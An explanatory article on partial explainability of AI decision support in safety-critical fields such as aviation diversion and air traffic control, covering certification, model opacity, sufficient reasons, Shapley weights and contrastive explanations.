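# Partial explainability of AI decision support in safety-critical domains

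## Decision support, opaque models and explanation

Partial explainability means giving users of an AI system a short summary of the evidence behind its advice, instead of a complete account of how the system produced it. It matters most in work where mistakes can be fatal and there is little time to read.

Suppose thunderstorms close an airliner's destination while the aircraft is still an hour away. The crew must divert (land somewhere other than planned), and a cockpit display recommends one airport and gives its reasons in one line: a dry runway that is long enough, good weather, and ample fuel on arrival. The system compared perhaps a dozen airports on many facts each, but the crew sees none of that comparison. The captain can accept the airport, reject it, or burn more fuel while looking further.

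Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested several prototypes of such displays with 32 professional pilots. One version lists the surrounding airports in a table, with runway, weather and operational information, flying time and remaining fuel. It sorts the airports by its own evaluation and labels up to three as recommended. It highlights criteria in yellow if an airport barely meets them and in red if it misses them. Pilots already have tools for most of this, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as often cumbersome and poorly connected. According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), the main difficulty in a diversion is gathering information from many sources and combining it.

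Decision support software recommends or ranks options while a person makes the decision. The operator is the person who uses the advice during the work, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a clinician. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced a system that advises controllers on flight routes. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reports that the system weighs 200 data points, including weather, traffic flow and flight paths. The agency says controllers make every final choice. No controller can read 200 inputs before each choice, so any explanation short enough to read in time has to leave most of them out.

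Automation that acts by itself differs from decision support. On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and its Garmin emergency system took over. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the system selected an airport in Colorado, flew there and landed, while the pilots monitored it and stood ready to resume control. Such a system can take a sound action and still give a wrong account of the situation. This one announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, which the aircraft's operating company says was untrue.

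The same task can be automated or handled by a person with decision support. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe two ways of rescheduling trains after a disruption. In one, the system detects the problem, chooses a remedy and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust its settings. In the other, an AI assistant proposes or checks alternatives, and the dispatcher weighs them against factors the system has no data on. In the second arrangement, an explanation can inform the dispatcher's decision before anything is done. But a dispatcher who approves a proposal without having time to examine it is close to being a supervisor of automation.

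### Safety-critical domains and certification

A domain is safety-critical when a wrong decision or a failed system can kill or injure people, or cut off a service that lives depend on. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power, railways and electricity grids are examples. Mussi and colleagues worked with operators of power, rail and air traffic networks and found that decisions in all three are very similar. Operators choose among a very large number of possible actions, with uncertain forecasts and conflicting objectives, and a local choice can cause problems elsewhere in the network.

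They also have limited time to decide. Grid engineers call the latest moment they can choose an action the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 14:30 and the remedy takes 20 minutes to work, the engineer must decide by 14:10, and reading an explanation uses up some of the time before then. Emergency medicine has the same problem. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 physicians and other clinicians on 12 simulated cases. In some cases the display only organized the incoming information, and in others it also recommended what to do. The simulated system was 75% accurate, so the clinicians could not safely follow it every time.

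In safety-critical domains, a system usually needs an authority's approval before anyone may rely on it. The most formal kind of approval is certification, in which the manufacturer presents evidence that the product meets set requirements, and the authority accepts or rejects it. In aviation, the amount of evidence depends on how much harm a failure could do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that each system receives an assurance level according to its criticality. For conventional software, engineers then work from written requirements and show that the product satisfies them.

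This method suits learned components poorly because no engineer wrote down their behavior. EASA therefore adds planned checks on the data, training and testing, which it calls learning assurance. In 2024, the agency said it would not initially accept learned components at the highest levels of criticality. Its binding rules are still being developed. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, that comments closed in March 2026, and that a second proposal will adapt the general standards to individual branches of aviation.

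Certification and explanation serve different needs. A certification authority judges the whole system in advance, across the conditions it is meant to handle. A captain deciding whether to divert has to judge a single recommendation, which may be wrong even if the system is right 99 times in 100.

### Learned models and two kinds of opacity

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. One rule might reject any airport where the aircraft would land with less than 45 minutes of fuel, and anyone who opens the program can find that line. A learned model gets its rules from examples. In supervised learning, which EASA's paper covers in most depth, developers collect a large set of inputs and the correct answer for each. The training program feeds an input to the model and measures how far the output is from the correct answer. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that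 determine how inputs become outputs, to shrink the gap. After many rounds, the model performs well on the examples and, if training has gone well, on new cases too.

A neural network is a learned model built from layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The arithmetic in any one unit is simple, but a large network has millions or billions of weights, and its output depends on all of them together. *HARVIS*, a research prototype for aircraft with a single pilot, uses networks with many layers to calculate a new path to landing after an emergency, drawing on data from previous flights and routine airport weather reports.

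A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing and then to follow instructions. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects one to a flight simulator. The software collects live flight data, weather and relevant passages from the aircraft's documentation, and the language model turns them into advice, for example on a suitable alternate airport after a failure.

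A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* uses the common term for such a model, "black box", meaning that users see what goes in and what comes out but not the workings in between. A model can be opaque for two separate reasons. It may be so complex that even someone who could see every weight could not read them as reasons. Or its owner may not disclose it, in which case even a simple formula is opaque to users.

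Secrecy and complexity also need different remedies. A contract or a law can force a vendor to disclose a model, but disclosure does not make a billion weights understandable. In October 2026 the aviation software company Jeppesen released the first of hundreds of planned AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to commercial users of its ForeFlight software. The company says that users can audit how the agents reach decisions (Daleo, 2026, *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*). Such an audit helps against secrecy, but how much it helps against complexity depends on whether the record shows what drove the decision or only gives a readable account of it.

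### What an explanation covers and where it comes from

The first generation of AI was easier to explain. Gunning and Aha recount in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that early systems reasoned by explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, although the traces often failed to give users the understanding they needed. Learned models then outperformed these systems but left no such trace. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year program to build learned models that users could understand and "appropriately trust". The program gave the field its usual name, explainable AI, or XAI. Its test plan compared full explanations with none and with deliberately incomplete ones, to find out which parts of an explanation made it effective.

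Gunning and Aha list a user's understanding of an individual decision and of the overall model as separate measures. An explanation of one output shows the crew why the system ranked this airport above the others today. An explanation of the whole model shows them how it generally assesses airports, such as how heavily it weighs fuel against weather, or in what conditions it tends to go wrong. Neither explanation can replace the other. A pilot who knows that the system generally ranks airports with long runways higher still does not know whether runway length decided this case, and even a hundred sound explanations of single cases may never cover the condition in which the model fails.

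A single case can sometimes expose a general fault. In work by the Swiss company Daedalean with EASA around 2021, an aircraft-detection neural network misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* traces the error to the training images, which showed a helicopter whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. This finding is valuable to a developer because it points to what the training data lacked, but a pilot in flight could do little with it beyond ignoring the alert.

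Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models can be read directly, so the model itself is the explanation. The standard example is a small decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. The diversion software of Zhang and colleagues is similarly readable because it evaluates airports on preset criteria that pilots can see and edit. When the display marks the fuel figure red, the pilot sees the result of a test the software actually applied.

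An opaque model needs an explanation added afterwards. One family of methods, which Gunning and Aha call model induction, treats the model as a black box. These methods change the input many times, observe the output, and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. The simpler model can agree with the original on most cases and still give the wrong reason for a particular one. A large language model can also write out reasons for its own advice, but these are further output from the same network and may or may not match what produced the recommendation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

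One possible reason not to use readable models everywhere is a loss of accuracy. Gunning and Aha saw a tension between performance and explainability, with deep networks the most accurate and hardest to explain, and decision trees the least accurate and easiest to explain. Their well-known graph of this trade-off is, by their own description, notional. It shows an expected relationship rather than measurements, so it cannot establish whether a particular task needs an opaque model. A readable model may well be unworkable for a system that has to interpret camera images or free text. It is much less obvious that ranking a dozen airports on fuel, runway and weather requires an opaque model.

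### Who asks for an explanation

The captain is only one of the people who might want to know why the system recommended that airport. EASA names four groups in aviation: those who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who later analyze what it did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators. *(Explainable) Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace Safety-Critical Systems* (Sutthithatip, Perinpanayagam and Aslam, 2022) uses three broader groups: creators, guarantors and interpreters. Neither scheme has a separate group for the people affected by a decision, such as passengers or patients, who matter more in medicine and in general law.

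| Audience | What they need to find out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to accept this recommendation | Seconds or minutes before acting |
| Developer | Where the model goes wrong, and why | During design and testing |
| Certifier | Whether the system meets its requirements across its conditions of use | Before approval |
| Accident investigator | What the system did on one occasion, and what led to it | Afterwards, from recorded data |
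| Person affected | Why a decision about them came out as it did, and whether to contest it | Usually afterwards |

Time accounts for much of the difference in what investigators and crews need. An investigator can spend months on a single flight and will want every recorded input, but the same file would be useless to the crew. Expertise also matters. EASA points out that details of a model's inner functioning may be very useful to a developer but incomprehensible to an end user, its term for the operator. It says developers and investigators want a very detailed view of the inside of the system, while end users want explanations suited to the operation at hand.

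According to EASA, an explanation should help build end users' trust and help them anticipate the system's behavior and understand its actions and decisions. DARPA's aim of appropriate trust is safer than simply building trust, because an explanation that only raised trust would make a crew trust bad advice as well as good, leaving them worse off when the system was wrong.

The crew whose destination has closed sees one line of explanation on a display. What makes that line a partial explanation, and what would a full one contain? Why might a designer who could show more choose to show less? When does the short explanation fail, either because it misdescribes the model or because it is accurate but does not help the crew notice bad advice?

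## What makes an explanation partial

A partial explanation summarizes some of the evidence or reasons behind one recommendation and leaves out the rest. The line on the diversion display is partial because it lists a few facts in one airport's favor but omits the comparison with the others.

The full reasoning is a complete account of how the system got from its input to its recommendation, in a form that people can follow. For software that tests airports against preset criteria, this would include every airport's figures, every criterion, the result of each test and the rule that turns the results into a ranking. It might fill several pages, but a patient reader could work through it by hand and reach the same recommendation.

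### Evidence, depth, audience and timing

An explanation can be partial in several ways at once. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership that includes the air traffic control provider NATS, builds software agents that control simulated traffic. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two of these agents. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon searches for the most efficient plans for many aircraft together. When a controller selects an aircraft, the display circles the "relevant aircraft", those that limit what the agent can safely and efficiently do with the selected one.

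The circles show only some of the evidence, since the rest of the traffic is unmarked, but they gave the controllers something to check. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which they considered negligible, and concluded that Hawk was being too cautious.

A circle also has little depth, because it shows that an aircraft mattered but not the predicted distance or the rule that made it matter. The controllers could not work out why Hawk kept steering one flight they would have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's display goes deeper, because it also draws the agent's plans for the selected aircraft and all the relevant ones. One controller saw the benefit but called the display "a lot to interpret".

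Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, discuss the same project and reach a similar conclusion. They think it helps an assessor watching live traffic to see which aircraft influenced an agent's decision, but that showing every branch of its decision tree is neither helpful nor practical. They cite EASA's guidance on the level of abstraction, the agency's term for how much detail an explanation gives. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification on explainability, lists completeness and depth as separate properties. A display can cover every aircraft in little detail or a single aircraft in great detail.

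What to leave out also depends on who is asking. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define explanation relative to what the listener already knows. They borrow the example of Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. A listener who knows only about his job or only about the danger of asbestos needs to hear the other fact. Similarly, a captain who has just read the weather report learns nothing from "good weather", but may not know whether the airport's landing aids are working.

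An explanation can also be partial because it comes too late. Falcon can show its plan before issuing the instructions to carry it out. Hawk plans nothing beyond its next instruction, so controllers can only infer its intentions afterwards from a scrolling list of what it has done. The project's software also keeps logs, but these help reviewers after the exercise rather than controllers deciding whether to allow a turn.

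### Chosen and forced partiality

An explanation is partial by choice when the designer could give a fuller account but shortens it for the operator. An engineer can inspect every branch of a rule-based agent's software, so a display that shows only circles is a design decision. Partiality is forced when nobody has a fuller account that people can understand. This is the case today for a large language model that recommends an airport, since nobody can read its weights as reasons.

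Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of language models, long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025). Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons (single units) even in models with trillions of parameters. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image network, but 99 to 100% were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the design. Even if his hypothesis holds, knowing what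 each neuron responds to is not enough to explain how all of them combined to produce one piece of advice.

Those who defend short explanations usually argue that operators have little time, and they assume that a longer account exists. With chosen partiality, developers can compare the summary with the full reasoning before the system enters service and correct it where it misleads, and investigators can later recover what it omitted. With forced partiality, people can still probe the model by changing its inputs, but they have no full account to check the summary against, so they may not know whether the missing part was trivial or decisive. A crew's shortage of time justifies a one-line display, but not the use of a system that nobody could explain much further.

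Some cases are harder to classify. If a vendor keeps a simple formula secret, the explanation is partial by choice, because the vendor could disclose more, but that choice serves the vendor rather than the crew. Falcon is less clear-cut. Its engineers can state exactly what it is designed to optimize, but the search that selected one set of plans may be too long for anyone to follow. A single product can also combine both kinds of partial explanation. For example, readable software might rank the airports using a visibility forecast from a neural network. The designer can choose how much of the ranking to show, but nobody can fully explain why the network predicts that the fog will clear.

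### What does not count as a partial explanation

A recommendation without evidence explains nothing. A confidence figure shows only how likely the advice is to be right, so "87% confident" gives the crew no fact to check against the weather report. A margin of error has the same limit. For example, Project Bluebird's software can draw a set of possible descents for an aircraft. Their spread shows how uncertain the prediction is, but not why the software predicts a descent of that shape.

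A justification composed after the decision is harder to recognize, because it can look exactly like an explanation. ISO/IEC's specification distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a justification, which gives information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. The reasons a language model writes for its advice may be only a justification. For example, the runway it mentions may really be long, and an excellent reason to land there, without having played any part in the recommendation.

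ISO/IEC counts both as explanations, provided people can understand them. The definition of a partial explanation is narrower because the factors given in the summary must have helped produce the recommendation. This is a requirement for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. The specification allows an explanation for end users to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness". That may suit a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again, but it suits a captain badly because a reason that had nothing to do with the advice is poor evidence of whether the system went wrong.

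At the other extreme, an explanation that describes the model's whole mechanism is not partial. If people can follow it, it gives them the model's full reasoning.

An alarm with no reason attached is normally just a bare output. But if a warning light comes on only when fuel falls below a fixed quantity, a pilot who knows this also knows the reason for the warning. In ISO/IEC's terms, the pilot can interpret the light even though it offers no explanation, because an explanation has to express something, whereas an interpretation can come directly from observation. If the same light depended on a neural network reading 40 sensors, the pilot would know only that something had set it off.

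A list of cited sources can be a partial explanation or only a justification. Suppose the language model lists a weather report and a page of the aircraft's manual beneath its advice. If those documents shaped the advice, the list is a partial explanation, though a shallow one, because it shows the pilot where to look but not which facts mattered or whether they counted for or against the advice. If the software searched for supporting documents after the model had generated its advice, the list is only a justification.

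The last case is a printout of all the network's weights. Together with the input and the network's design, the weights determine the output, so in one sense nothing is missing. But ISO/IEC notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, and a pilot reading one weight per second without a break would need almost 32 years to read a billion. The printout would also be the same for every flight, so it could not show what mattered on a particular one.

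A record of the network's internal activity during one calculation would at least be specific to that calculation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) say that people cannot understand such records when they are only lists of numbers. They trained language models to translate the numbers into readable text, but the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

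Terminology varies across the field. ISO/IEC uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for anything that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behavior. Procter and colleagues distinguish explainability, which concerns how an agent decides, from interpretability, which concerns why. EASA uses "operational explainability" to mean giving operators understandable information on how the system reached its results.

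### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists have an exact test of whether a summary names enough facts to settle the outcome. Let x be the list of facts the system has about a case, and f(x) its output. A set S of those facts is a sufficient reason for the output if every input z that agrees with x on S gets the same output:

f(z) = f(x) for every z that matches x on all the facts in S.

A set S of input facts guarantees a result if no change in the other facts can alter that result while the facts in S stay the same. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced this idea as a "PI-explanation", and *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls it a sufficient reason. Both require the set to be minimal, which means that removing any fact would break the guarantee. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and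 colleagues, 2020) does not require this, so under its definition the whole input is always a sufficient reason for the result.

A hypothetical system recommends a diversion airport if the runway is long enough (R) and either visibility is good (V) or an instrument landing system works (I). An instrument landing system guides aircraft to the runway by radio, so they can land in poor visibility. In symbols, the rule is f = R and (V or I). On a given night, all three conditions are true, so the system recommends the airport.

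| Facts the summary names | What could still be false | Is the recommendation guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| R | V and I | No, because both could be false |
| V, I | R | No, because the runway could be too short |
| R, V | I | Yes |
| R, I | V | Yes |
| R, V, I | Nothing | Yes, with one fact more than necessary |

Neither good visibility (V) nor a working instrument landing system (I) is enough without a long runway (R). That leaves two minimal sufficient reasons, {R, V} and {R, I}. One display could show "long runway, good visibility" and another "long runway, instrument landing system working", and both would be correct.

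A captain could easily misread either explanation. If the display mentions visibility and fog then rolls in, the recommendation still holds because the landing system works, but the captain would naturally conclude otherwise. A sufficient reason shows what is enough for the result, but little about what the result depends on. To understand that, the captain would need to know that losing R alone, or V and I together, could overturn the recommendation.

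*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a university rejects an applicant. The rejection has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is a low test score, a medium grade average and a failed interview, and the other is a failed essay and the failed interview. The failed interview appears in both, so it was necessary for the rejection, but an applicant who saw only one reason could not tell this. The two reasons also differ in length, so a reason from which nothing can be removed is not always the shortest.

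All the sufficient reasons for a decision follow from a single formula, which *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) calls the complete reason. For tonight's airport, the complete reason is the rule itself, R and (V or I), which a display could show in one line as "long runway, and either good visibility or a working instrument landing system". Leaving out part of such a small rule would gain little, but with hundreds of inputs, the complete reason may be far too long to show.

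The test is also limited because a sufficient reason is guaranteed to be a justification, in ISO/IEC's terms, but may not be a rationale. Two programs can apply this same rule in different orders. One checks visibility first and, if it is good, never checks the landing system. The other checks the landing system first and, if it is working, never checks visibility. They give the same output for every input, so they have the same sufficient reasons. When visibility is good and the landing system is working, "long runway, instrument landing system working" is therefore a sufficient reason for the first program's output, even though it includes a fact the program never read.

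Real diversion displays also compare airports, which makes sufficiency much harder to achieve. A dry runway, good weather and ample fuel may be enough to make an airport acceptable, but they guarantee that it is the best choice only if no other airport could do better. A sufficient reason for ranking it first would normally have to include facts about the other airports, and the one-line summary includes none.

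### How hard it is to find the shortest reason

A designer who wants a short display needs the smallest sufficient reason, the one with the fewest facts. Three facts give eight sets to try, and 20 give about a million, which a computer can manage. The FAA's route system has 200 data points, which give more than 10^60 sets, too many to try. Barceló and colleagues determined whether a quicker method exists for three kinds of model, restricted to yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

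| Model | Checking a proposed reason | Finding the smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A method is "fast" if its running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder. A computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step would still have to do a large search to solve them.

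A linear model adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose runway length is worth 5 points, fuel 3, visibility 2 and the landing system 2, and the model recommends any airport with at least 8. If all four facts are true, the designer can find the smallest set that guarantees the recommendation by starting with the heaviest fact and adding the next heaviest until the total reaches 8. Runway length and fuel are enough, so the other two facts cannot change the outcome.

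For a decision tree, checking a proposed reason is easy. The program follows every branch that the named facts leave open and checks whether they all end in the same answer. It can also find a minimal reason quickly by starting with all the facts and dropping them one at a time, as long as the rest are still sufficient. But this may miss the smallest reason. If the program began by dropping the rejected applicant's essay, it would end up with the list of three facts instead of the list of two. Finding the smallest reason is hard even for decision trees, the standard example of a readable model.

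Checking whether a set of facts guarantees a neural network's output is hard, because some combination of values for the other facts may change the output. Finding the smallest such set also requires searching through the candidate sets.

These are worst-case results, a limitation Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not measure how well people understand an explanation. A small tree or a network with a dozen inputs may cause no trouble, but a designer cannot count on finding the shortest guaranteed summary for a large network in the time a crew has to decide. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) recounts later research that found similar difficulties for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees.

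### Reasons that hold most of the time

The strict definition has another drawback. It demands that the output stay the same for every possible combination of the unnamed facts, however unlikely, and this can make the reasons too long to be useful. The probabilistic version asks only that the output stay the same with probability at least δ (delta), a number the designer chooses:

Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S ) ≥ δ.

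The probability depends on how common different inputs are, which in practice usually means how often they appear in past data. Setting δ to 1 gives the strict version again.

In the diversion example, suppose visibility is good 80% of the time and the landing system works 90% of the time, independently of each other. Visibility is poor while the landing system is down only 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so the long runway alone is enough to produce the recommendation with probability 0.98. If the designer has set δ at 0.95, the display may show only "long runway".

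This explanation is short and meets the standard, but it ignores the cases in which the crew can neither see the runway nor find it by radio. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) describes the trade-off as easier interpretation in return for explanations that hold for most inputs but not all. In safety-critical work, the remaining inputs may be the ones that matter most. A high δ calculated from routine flights is also weak evidence about an emergency, when bad weather and equipment failure may well occur together.

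Allowing exceptions makes reasons shorter, but it does not make them easier to find. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that finding the smallest such set is hard for NP^PP, a class that combines search with counting possible cases, and considers exact computation unlikely to be practical. The quick method for decision trees also becomes unreliable, because adding a true fact can now weaken a reason. Suppose visibility is poor tonight but the landing system works. "Long runway" still has a probability of 0.98, but "long runway, poor visibility" has only 0.90, because the outcome then depends on the landing system. A program that drops facts one at a time may therefore stop at a set from which it can remove no single fact, even though a much smaller set would pass. For decision trees, finding a probabilistic reason that cannot be shortened is NP-hard, meaning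 at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

"Partial explanation" also has a technical meaning in this field. Halpern and Pearl introduce it when they add probability to their account of causes, and *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) rates the quality of such explanations with a pair of numbers. An explanation is partial in this sense if it meets the requirements only with some probability, whereas an operator's summary is partial because it leaves things out. "Long runway" is partial in both senses, and the display would not show the captain that it meets the requirements only with some probability.

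Bassan and colleagues found that the problem is easier for a model as a whole than for a single decision. Even for neural networks, a program can quickly find a set of inputs that is enough, on average over a fixed dataset, to determine the model's output, and that would no longer be enough if any input were removed. For a single decision, the corresponding problem remains hard, and under standard assumptions no method can guarantee to come within any fixed factor of the smallest set in reasonable time. The easier result could therefore help a certifier, but not a captain asking about one airport tonight, because that question concerns a single decision.

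## What a summary of the evidence can contain and how it is made

Finding a short guaranteed reason can take too long for the models that most need explaining, so designers mostly use other kinds of summary. These may give each fact a weight, show what would change the advice, or compare the case with earlier ones. They may also warn the operator about doubtful advice or state the reasons in sentences.

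### Weights on the input factors

A factor weight is a number that shows how much one input contributed to the output. The crudest version has only two values, relevant and irrelevant, like the circles on Project Bluebird's displays. Hawk, the rule-following agent, circles every aircraft that risks coming too close to the selected one. According to Procter and colleagues, Falcon, the optimizing agent, first looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector. It then identifies the aircraft that constrain this plan, adds any that constrain those, and plans for the whole group together. A circle on Falcon's display can therefore mark an aircraft that never comes near the selected one but restricts a third aircraft that does. The controller cannot tell from the circle alone whether an aircraft affects the selected one directly or through another aircraft.

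The best-known method for calculating finer weights comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing winnings among players who had earned them together. Computer scientists apply it to models by treating the inputs as players and the output as the winnings. The calculation needs a baseline, which is a reference case to compare today's case with. Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in S have today's values and the others have their baseline values. The weight of input i is

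φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when input i switches from its baseline value to today's. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i. The weight is thus the average effect of switching input i, over every order in which the inputs could switch.

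The rule in the diversion example is R and (V or I), where R means the runway is long enough, V means visibility is good, and I means the instrument landing system is working. All three are true tonight. The baseline is an airport where all three are false, and a recommendation counts as 1 and no recommendation as 0. The three facts can become true in six different orders.

| Order of switching to true | Fact that brings about the recommendation |
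|---|---|
| R, V, I | V |
| R, I, V | I |
| V, R, I | R |
| V, I, R | R |
| I, R, V | R |
| I, V, R | R |

Runway length changes the result in four of the six orders, so its weight is 2/3. Visibility and the landing system each change it in one order, so each has a weight of 1/6. The weights add up to 1, which is the difference between tonight's output and the baseline's. Shapley's rule always produces weights that add up to this difference.

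A display could draw these weights as three bars, and the captain would see at once that the runway mattered most. But the bars don't show that visibility and the landing system can replace each other. If fog rolls in, the captain could conclude from the bars that the recommendation has lost a sixth of its support, when in fact it doesn't change as long as the landing system works. If the landing system also fails, the recommendation no longer holds, although the two bars made up only a third of the total.

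The weights also depend on the baseline. Suppose the airline's database contains only airports with long enough runways, so the designer chooses a baseline in which R is true and V and I are false. R is now the same in the baseline and at the actual airport, so its weight falls from 2/3 to zero, while V and I get 1/2 each. The airport, the rule and the night haven't changed, and both sets of weights are correct. The first set is relative to an airport that meets none of the three conditions, and the second to one that meets only the runway condition. A captain needs to know the baseline to interpret the bars.

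When a model has hundreds of inputs, there are again too many sets to try, so the program estimates the weights by averaging the results from a random sample of the possible orders. There is a fast exact method for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees. Another common technique, LIME, is a form of model induction. It fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of the input, giving the closest copies the most influence. The coefficients of this linear model are the weights, and they can vary with the size of the alterations.

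Some neural networks calculate attention scores, which look like weights and control how strongly the network draws on one part of its input while processing another. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) describes a network trained on surveillance data from the airspace around Incheon airport in South Korea, and uses its attention scores to measure each aircraft's influence on the overall traffic. The scores require little extra computation because the network already calculates them. Unlike a Shapley weight, an attention score is not calculated by comparing outputs with and without a factor, so a high score does not establish that removing the aircraft would change the output.

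### What would have to change

A contrastive explanation shows what would have to change for the advice to change. To find one, a program searches for the input z that is closest to the current input x, by some distance measure d(x, z), and whose output f(z) differs from f(x).

Tonight's airport has two such contrasts. The system would stop recommending it if R became false, or if V and I both did. These follow from the two minimal sufficient reasons, {R, V} and {R, I}, because a change can overturn the recommendation only if it breaks both of them. Losing the runway breaks both, while losing visibility breaks only the first. A contrast would also have shown the rejected university applicant that passing the interview would have been enough to change the result.

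Contrasts also give a crew a list of things to watch. A captain who reads "still suitable in fog, provided the landing system works" knows to ask the airport about that system if the weather gets worse. Contrasts are easier to compute than the shortest sufficient reasons. Barceló and colleagues showed that a program can quickly find the smallest change for linear models and decision trees. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, so it is hard, but probably easier than finding the smallest sufficient reason.

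"Smallest" is hard to define. Someone has to decide whether losing ten minutes of fuel is a bigger change than gaining five knots of crosswind, and a different weighting can produce a different explanation. The smallest change may also be useless. A runway can close during a flight but won't get shorter, so a designer may want to limit the search to facts that could change before landing. A contrast also includes only what would change the decision, so it leaves out facts that support the advice by a wide margin.

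People often ask "why?" with a particular alternative in mind, such as the airport they would have picked themselves. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describes a cockpit assistant called COMBI that offers up to three diversion airports. It takes less than a minute to do what he says takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes, and the pilots can question its selection on several parameters. A program can answer "why not the other airport?" by listing the factors on which the two airports differ and marking those that would reverse the ranking if they were equal. Kirwan also suggests showing the trade-offs behind the advice and any data that the system discarded as irrelevant. A display that made this comparison for every rejected airport would be long. Comparing the winner only with the runner-up would keep it short, but would not help a captain who had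 a third airport in mind.

### Similar past cases

Doctors and pilots often reason from precedent, and software can support this by retrieving earlier cases that resemble the present one. The usual method is to treat each case as a list of numbers and measure the distance between lists:

d(x, z) = √( Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − zⱼ)² ),

where xⱼ and zⱼ are the values of factor j in the two cases and wⱼ is the importance that the designer gives to that factor. The program then displays the nearest few cases and what happened in them, for example that crews in four of the five most similar diversions chose the same airport.

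The weights in this formula can change which past case counts as most similar. For example, one past diversion might have had the same fuel as tonight's but a runway 100 meters shorter, and another an identical runway but 20 minutes less fuel. If every wⱼ is 1, the first is 100 units away and the second is 20, so the program would rank the second as more similar, though most pilots would disagree. With images, developers often measure distance between the network's internal numbers instead, which brings the comparison closer to what the model responds to but makes "similar" harder for people to interpret.

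Examples can expose a mistake faster than a list of weights. Daedalean's system mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, and a pilot who saw the helicopter image behind that error next to the camera picture would dismiss the alert immediately. Examples may also help people with little experience. Kirwan points out that future pilots who have always had such systems may be unable to compare the advice with what they have learned without it, as today's pilots can.

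Retrieved cases do not show which of the shared features led to the advice, or whether the earlier crews were right or merely lucky. They also may not be reasons for the advice. They produce it if the system takes a vote among the nearest cases, but they only justify it if a neural network makes the recommendation and a separate search finds precedents afterwards.

### Confidence, sets of answers and range warnings

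Confidence figures often appear next to explanations and affect how operators read them. Many models produce these figures automatically by converting their final scores into numbers that add up to 1 across the possible answers. These numbers should be called probabilities only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, the model is right in about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80%. Developers test this by grouping past cases by confidence and calculating the share of correct answers in each group.

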